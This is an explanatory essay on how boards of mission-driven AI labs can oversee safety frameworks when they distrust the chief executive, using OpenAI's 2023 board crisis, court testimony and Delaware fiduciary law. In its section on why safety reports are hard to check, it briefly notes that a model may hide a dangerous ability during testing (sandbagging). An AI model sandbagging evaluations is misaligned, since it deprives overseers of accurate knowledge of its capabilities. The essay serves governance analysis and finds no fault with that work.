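# How the board of a mission-driven AI lab can oversee safety commitments when it no longer trusts the chief executive

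## What these boards are for and why they depend on the chief executive

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation, whether a business or a charity. Directors appoint the chief executive, set that person's pay and can dismiss them. They also approve budgets, large deals and changes of strategy. Management, meaning the chief executive and the staff below, runs the organisation from day to day by hiring people, building products and signing contracts. A typical board meets several times a year, reads papers that management has prepared, questions the executives who present them, and votes.

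A few artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are mission-driven labs, meaning that their founding documents bind them to a public purpose as well as, or ahead of, profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published safety commitments, which are rules on how they test their models, what safeguards they apply and when they will hold a model back. Their boards have the extra job of seeing that management keeps to the purpose and the rules, but most of what directors know about the company comes from the chief executive. This can go badly, as it did in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

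### The legal forms and the safety rules

A nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. It can still control a business, in which case it is called a nonprofit parent. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

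A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. A PBC director can defend a vote to delay a profitable model for two months of extra testing, but a director who votes to release it can usually claim to have balanced the interests too. OpenAI's commercial company is under a stricter rule, which Delaware's attorney general secured in 2025. On safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' returns.

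The safety commitments are mostly in a document called a frontier safety framework, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most capable models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to the paper, a good framework rests on if-then rules. If a measure of danger passes a set threshold, a measure of protection must pass a matching one. If the company cannot meet the protection threshold, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

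A lab commits not to release a model above a stated level of risk without stated safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives a current example. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which requires stronger safeguards under the company's framework.

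### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company beneath it, OpenAI Group PBC, which raises money and sells products. The Foundation held 26% of the company's stock when the restructuring closed, and special voting rights let it appoint and replace all the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety across the organisation and can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, has the same arrangement. He researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people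 intend.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no nonprofit parent, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The co-founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

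At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the SSC can intervene. The chief executive therefore makes the decision that the directors oversee and supplies much of what they know about how he made it. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a question.

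### Where the directors' information comes from

Many directors have demanding jobs elsewhere. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members of Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added two directors, each of whom runs a large financial company, to both OpenAI boards. Such directors know a good deal about how big institutions go wrong, but they will not read training logs themselves. A frontier lab produces far more test results than any board could read, so somebody has to choose the few dozen pages that the directors see.

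Boards have decent reasons to leave that choice to the chief executive. The directors want one person to answer for the company, and a chief executive can't do that well if staff take questions and hints from seven directors at once. The chief executive also usually knows which problems matter. In ordinary times, the arrangement works well enough that people don't think about it.

When a board relies on the chief executive for information, its directors can't see how that information was selected. A chief executive who wants a release to go ahead doesn't have to lie about it. It is enough to leave out one disputed test, describe a disagreement among the researchers as settled, or put the risk discussion at the end of a long agenda. The directors still get a packet that looks complete. It therefore matters who runs the meeting. OpenAI counts Bret Taylor, who chairs both its boards, as independent,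 whereas Anthropic's chair is one of its two most senior managers. Anthropic has a lead independent director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Companies commonly create that post so that someone outside management can press for items on the agenda.

OpenAI's structure has some protection against this, though less than it first appears. Under the commitments that Delaware's attorney general obtained, Kolter may attend all board and committee meetings of the commercial company. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety and security. These rights are broad, but they don't help him learn of a worrying result that management hasn't shared with any of those directors. The same commitments give the nonprofit access to the company's models and employees, which may be more useful to a suspicious director than attending meetings.

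### Three questions for a distrustful board

If the directors of such a lab no longer believe their chief executive, they have to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the company followed its safety rules, whether the rules are good enough, and whether the directors can believe the next report.

Someone with access to the records can in principle check whether the company followed its rules, including whether staff ran the required tests on the version of the model that was released and whether the safeguards were working on the day of release. In practice, vague wording makes this difficult. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to the biggest steps, including pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. If the rule is that management may consider a pause,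 a brief conversation satisfies it. Regulators will face the same difficulty. California's SB-53, a law on large AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

A lab can also follow all its rules and still release a dangerous model, because it wrote the rules before it had seen the model. The companies more or less concede this. Anthropic warned investors that it could give no assurance that it would "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026 (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The SSC can also halt a release that the risk thresholds would allow, and that power would have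 little point unless the thresholds might be wrong.

It is harder to say how bad the frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score of the twelve companies, at 34%, and the median was 18%. But they scored the companies' 2025 documents, not their conduct, and used criteria from industries with decades of practice. The scores are therefore weak evidence that any particular model is unsafe, and better evidence that a director cannot show the rules are adequate by pointing to the text.

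Whether the directors can believe the next report is a question about the future, and the answer determines how much work the other two questions take. If the board trusts its chief executive, it can ask whether the staff ran the tests and accept the answer; otherwise it must ask somebody else. A reassuring answer about the past doesn't restore trust, because an investigator might establish that the last release complied with every rule and the directors could still have no idea whether they would hear about a breach in the next one. Conversely, a chief executive who breaks a rule and tells the board the same afternoon has created a compliance problem but also given the board some reason to keep believing what it hears.

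### Distrust without proof

Directors can lose trust in a chief executive without finding misconduct. To show misconduct, they need evidence of something the person did, such as making a false statement or concealing a document. Distrust is a judgement about how far to rely on somebody, and it can build up from many small episodes, each with an innocent explanation, until the directors find that they are checking everything. OpenAI's crisis seems to have been of this kind. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review traced the board's decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

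A board may have to act at that stage, because the person under suspicion holds much of the evidence that would prove or clear up misconduct, and the lab keeps releasing models in the meantime. Suppose the directors think there is a one-in-five chance that the safety report on a coming model leaves out something serious. A civil claim against the chief executive would fail on those odds, since the claimant normally has to show that the allegation is more likely true than not. But one in five is a lot of doubt when voting on a model that might help people hack hospitals or power grids. The directors can decide not to rely on the report without proving misconduct.

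A board's distrust of its chief executive can be mistaken. It can come from a personal feud or a faction on the board, and a board that treats suspicion as guilt may lose a good chief executive and much of the staff. OpenAI's directors faced an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors within days of firing Sam Altman in 2023. I think this risk is more a reason to match each step to the evidence than a reason to wait.

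Directors can ask for the raw test results, or for a second opinion on them, without accusing anyone and with little disruption. Dismissing the chief executive is very disruptive, and directors who do it on distrust alone will have to defend the decision with very little evidence.

### Why safety reports are harder to check than accounts

Boards have long experience of doubting what a chief executive says about money, and a director who distrusts the profit figure can turn to an outside auditor. Accounting standards set out how a company records its revenue. The auditor tests the books against those standards and can write to the bank to ask how much is in the account.

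For safety, a board has far fewer checks to rely on. OpenAI signed up four outside organisations in November 2026 as "embedded assessors", researchers who examine a lab's safety work from the inside, and acknowledged in a statement to NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Companies' internal checks are also weak, at least on paper. Seven of the twelve frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on internal audit.

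The results also need interpreting. When a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack the ability, the testers may not have been skilful enough to draw it out, or the model may have hidden it, which researchers call sandbagging. Two competent people can read the same result differently, and a director whose career was in banking is not qualified to decide between them. A chief executive can therefore give the board the more convenient of two honest opinions, and it is very hard to call that misconduct afterwards.

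An auditor checks a company's bank balance with the bank rather than taking the company's word for it, but a board has no comparable outside source for safety. The unreleased model, the test logs and the staff's messages are all on the company's own systems, and the people in charge of them may stand to make a lot of money from a release. NPR puts each Anthropic co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. That does not show that anyone distorts a report, but it is a reason for the board not to rely on the executives' good character alone.

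OpenAI's terms for one of its assessors, Apollo Research, illustrate this. The AI commentator thezvi reproduces them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, far more than outsiders usually get. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI has replied to critics that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

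Those terms bind outsiders who intend to publish, and a director has stronger access rights. But a director who asks for the test logs still depends on the company's staff to find them, say whether the set is complete, and explain what they mean. Most of those staff ultimately report to the chief executive.

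## How OpenAI's board lost trust in its chief executive in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was still a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business, and six people sat on the nonprofit's board. Three of them worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three directors worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner researched AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman.

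Most of the public evidence about the board's reasons comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, filed against it in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. His lawyers questioned many of the people involved under oath, in pretrial interviews (depositions) and in front of a jury in spring 2026. The court ruled against him, according to KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics*.

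Sworn testimony is better evidence than a podcast interview or an unnamed source in a magazine, because lying under oath is a crime. But few of these witnesses were neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the decision they were defending. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, have each since founded an AI company, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition.

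### What the directors say they learned late or wrongly

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She said this hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board knowing little, and that she had come to believe Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director then, testified that the whole board had complained about the lack of notice. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But McCauley, who has no such tie to Musk, also testified that Altman's silence about the launch was among the reasons for firing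 him.

The directors learned that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which backed young companies, from replies to an email D'Angelo sent to the board and some executives. He had written it after founders and investors at a dinner asked him about the fund's structure and possible conflicts of interest. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published parts of the deposition in which Toner described this. Altman's ownership bothered the directors because he counted as an independent director, which at OpenAI meant one with no financial interest in the company.

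Altman said he didn't benefit from the fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a press account by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. Hagey put the fund's size at $175 million. Altman may well be right that he didn't benefit, but the directors had been treating him as independent without knowing that he owned the fund.

The more serious complaints were about safety reviews. OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint committee, the deployment safety board (DSB), that reviewed new models and features before release. The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

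McCauley confirmed under oath, in answer to a lawyer's question, that Altman's statement that all three enhancements had approval was a factor in his dismissal. The claim that only one had been approved comes from Hagey. If it is right, Altman gave the directors a false answer on a point that anyone with the DSB's records could have checked.

Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and McCauley testified that Altman did not tell the board. According to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

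Murati gave the best sworn account of a false statement by Altman, which he made to her rather than to the directors. In a deposition that the court heard in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need DSB review. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model.

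McCauley's deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that the directors saw screenshots about the exchange. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* connects this episode with the test in India, but McCauley's deposition treats them as separate incidents. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. According to Murati's account, however, the review did happen, because she didn't take Altman's word for it.

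Toner told the jury that no single incident had led to the board's decision. She said the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said they took so long to act because Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation. After years of this, the four directors concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

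### The fight over board seats

The directors and Altman also disagreed about who should sit on the board. In April 2023, according to Toner's deposition, Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe, which ran on language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. The directors had already discussed conflicts and decided that the limit was a company training its own competing models, which Quora did not do. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo was both a customer and a director and that this was causing communication problems inside the company.

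Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo before anyone tried to remove D'Angelo from the board. She later found out that Altman had either never had the conversation or never used it to try to fix the problem. She believed Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in 2022. She was inferring their motives, and D'Angelo did have some conflict of interest because he bought from the company he oversaw. But if a chief executive can remove the most inquisitive director, the board will ask few hard questions afterwards.

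The board was trying to recruit new members at the time. Heath reports that the candidates included the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Toner testified that Altman stalled, contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety expert, and generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background instead. She also testified that he suggested contributing several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of the politician Will Hurd, whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

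The deadlock may have hurt Altman. Several directors had left for unrelated reasons and had not been replaced, so four votes were enough to remove him. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He agreed that he had been waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". So some of the evidence the directors received in autumn 2023 came from someone who had already decided that Altman should go.

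In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said in the podcast interview that Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board. McCauley said under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. The directors could check that claim without asking anyone at the company, unlike the claims about safety reviews, because McCauley knew what she had said.

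Sutskever also objected to the paper. He testified that he found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to have written, and that at one point he had supported asking Toner to leave. It is fair to argue that directors shouldn't publicly praise a competitor in ways that make their own company look worse, but Altman could have made that argument to the board without attributing it to McCauley.

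### Sutskever's memo

Talk of dismissing Altman began in earnest in the autumn. Toner testified that it started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about him. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* (2024) reports the 2024 interview in which she said that two executives had described "psychological abuse", sent the directors screenshots, and seen no point in giving Altman feedback because they didn't believe he would change. She added that both had since tried to minimise what they told the board.

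After several conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting material. In his October 2025 deposition, which a forum user posted in part as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that D'Angelo had most likely made the request. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He testified that he thought Altman should be fired. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman, which may explain why thezvi, following the *New Yorker*, gives the total as seventy pages.

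Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

The memo's weakness was its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once led, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he didn't check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has disputed the *New Yorker*'s later account of that departure. Sutskever also didn't ask Brockman about a damaging claim about Brockman's previous job.

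Sutskever hadn't verified his claim about the safety review either. In the memo, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion, but he never spoke to Kwon, and he testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't recall discussing this with the directors. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't approached the people he named, he said that it hadn't occurred to him.

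Sutskever told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but said he had learned no facts that changed his view of Altman. The memo had no first-hand support for its GPT-4 Turbo claim, but Murati has since provided it in her deposition. The Y Combinator claim still rests on Murati's account of what Lightcap said.

Secrecy made the checking harder. Each extra interview would have raised the chance that Altman heard about the plan, and the directors had some reason to fear how he would respond. But because they involved so few people, they relied heavily on two executives, Sutskever and Murati, who both publicly supported Altman's return within days of his removal.

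### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Brockman described the next day on the social network X. At noon, he wrote, Altman joined a video meeting with the whole board except Brockman, and Sutskever told Altman he was fired. Shortly afterwards, Sutskever told Brockman he was off the board. The directors wanted Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned that evening.

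The board's public statement gave little explanation. It said that Altman had not been consistently candid, that this had hindered the directors' work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that OpenAI declined to answer questions about what he had been less than candid about. Microsoft's first response was mild, saying that it remained committed to Murati and her team.

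The executives soon told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case. Hagey reports that at one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise.

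That weekend, the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he didn't know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The board held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the discussions ended almost immediately.

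The board issued a second statement on Sunday, standing by its decision and saying that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one. The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over the 14 hours to Monday morning. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered "directionally very bad". She hoped that Nadella could help undo the decision.

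Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept. They objected to how the board had removed Altman and Brockman, and to its replacement of Murati two days later. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, also signed.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. The new members included Bret Taylor, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board, and she recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor had mentioned in his interview with D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever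 said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers.

### How Altman, Taylor and Murati answer

Altman denied the charge of dishonesty in court in May 2026, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Molo pressed him on whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to the German broadcaster DW. He accepted that people he had done business with had called him deceptive, telling Molo, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

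These general denials don't settle what he told the directors about the DSB. People who took part in a call after the firing told the *New Yorker* that the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this. Even if he did, he had just lost his job, and the remark is too ambiguous to count as a confession.

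Taylor replied to Toner on OpenAI's behalf in 2024. He said the company was disappointed that she kept revisiting the subject, and he cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to Taylor, the review found that the old board had not acted out of worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was moving, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

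Taylor's statement and Toner's complaint can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Toner complained that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't know how well those processes were working. Directors in that position may have no particular fear about any product on sale, but they can no longer find out whether they should.

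Murati criticised Altman but wanted him to stay on as chief executive. She testified that he had misled her about a safety review, set executives against each other and undermined her in her job. She called her criticism "completely management related". She also said that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing, and that they had not followed a process anyone could trust. Someone can consistently think that a chief executive is unreliable and that removing him without explanation will wreck the company.

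Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati was the person best placed to do that. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the firing, Toner said, but she didn't seem interested in telling her team so.

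### Information, preparation and bargaining power

The board's first problem was that it wasn't reliably informed, and this went on for years. By their own accounts, the directors often learned things by luck. D'Angelo found something out at a dinner, McCauley from an employee who caught her leaving a meeting, and Toner from Twitter. Directors who find things out this way can't tell how much they have missed. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice, McCauley spoke of "real doubts" about whether the directors could believe Altman. By autumn 2023 those doubts applied to everything he told them, even what was true.

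The board handled the dismissal badly mostly because it was unprepared. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience in board matters. They had not confirmed the claims in his memo with the people it named, made sure that their interim chief executive would defend the decision in public, or prepared an explanation for the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. The directors may have stayed vague because the details would have pointed to Murati as a source. But one documented example that she and Kwon were willing to confirm, such as the GPT-4 Turbo episode, would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

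Better preparation might not have saved the decision, because the directors could not make employees stay and work for a new chief executive. The employees had an alternative, since Microsoft was discussing a plan to hire them. During those discussions, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Sutskever denied that he had worried about his own stake. He said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

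Some employees signed the letter without much faith in Altman. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who later left because she thought OpenAI was giving up on that work, told the jury she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Proof that Altman had misled the board might not have stopped employees like her from signing. They also needed to believe that OpenAI would survive without him, and the directors had no plan that could persuade them it would.

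## What directors owe the mission and who can enforce it

Sutskever recalled Toner saying in 2023 that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That view fits the law on nonprofit directors, who serve the charity's purpose and for whom any business the charity controls is a means to that purpose. Directors of an ordinary company could hardly take the same view of its collapse, because their stockholders would lose their money. Mission-driven labs now combine the two legal forms, so a director's freedom to act against a chief executive depends partly on which board the director sits on.

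### What each kind of director owes

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation, not for themselves or for whoever put them on the board.

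A nonprofit's directors owe this loyalty to its charitable purpose. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI recorded that the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. Delaware law already required this, but OpenAI has now promised it to a state official who can go to court over the agreement. A Foundation director may therefore vote for a step that costs the commercial company billions of dollars if the director honestly and carefully concludes that it serves the mission.

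Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance interests, but this duty is very easy to satisfy. A director satisfies it by making an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. The same section gives the public no right to enforce this duty. For example, someone who fears that an Anthropic model will help criminals attack a hospital cannot sue Anthropic's directors for giving too little weight to the hospital's patients.

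The law on public benefit corporations lets directors put safety first but rarely requires them to. A stockholder who objected to a safety delay would have great trouble showing that no sensible person would have approved it, and the same test protects a reckless board just as much.

OpenAI Group PBC's charter says that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This clause replaces the usual balancing of interests on those issues, and the memorandum expressly rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The clause relies on Delaware law, which lets a charter change the ordinary rules on how a board manages a company. The clause also covers everything that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role.

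Suppose the directors are deciding whether to delay releasing a model. Ordinary balancing would let them weigh a small extra risk to the public against a large loss of revenue, but under the mission-only clause, a director who votes for release because the delay would hurt the share price has breached the charter.

### What the mission-only clause leaves open

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues". A vote on releasing a model with dangerous cyber abilities surely counts. It is less clear whether the clause covers the annual budget, which determines how many people test the models, or a contract that commits the company to deliver a model by a certain date. Management could present either as a commercial matter, and the directors would then go back to balancing the mission against other interests.

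The wording also leaves unclear whether dismissing a chief executive is a safety issue. If directors want to remove someone because they can no longer believe the safety reports, they have a good argument that it is, and that they therefore must not consider what investors would think. The opposing argument is that the chief executive runs the whole business, so the decision affects much more than safety.

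Directors can also bring money back into the discussion as part of the mission. OpenAI needs revenue to build advanced AI, and a director might sincerely believe that the world is safer if OpenAI builds it before a less careful company does. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed". A director who accepts that view can vote for a wide release and honestly say that only the mission counted. The clause removes one bad reason for a release, but it can't settle a disagreement about what the mission requires.

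The overlap between OpenAI's two boards causes little legal trouble on safety, because both boards have the same mission and the company's directors may consider nothing else on safety questions. But on commercial questions, the same person has to balance stockholders' interests as a director of the company and serve only the charity as a director of the nonprofit. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors on the difference, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The outside lawyers' involvement is more reassuring, because the compliance officer works for the business that the directors are supposed to oversee.

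### The duty of oversight

The rules above apply when a board makes a decision. If the board distrusts its chief executive, it may also worry that management won't bring it the decision. The duty of oversight, part of the duty of loyalty, covers directors who did nothing because they didn't know.

Delaware judges developed the duty mainly in derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The stockholder must normally show first that the current board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue, for example because most of its members would face a serious risk of liability.

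*Caremark*, decided in 1996, concerned a health care company that had pleaded guilty to a felony over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct, and Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for getting information to them. But he called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which a plaintiff could hope to win.

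The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* and set out two ways to breach it. Directors can fail entirely to set up a reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warning signs. In either case, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The bank's reporting system had failed, but the directors won because they had made a real attempt to have one, with a compliance department that reported to them regularly.

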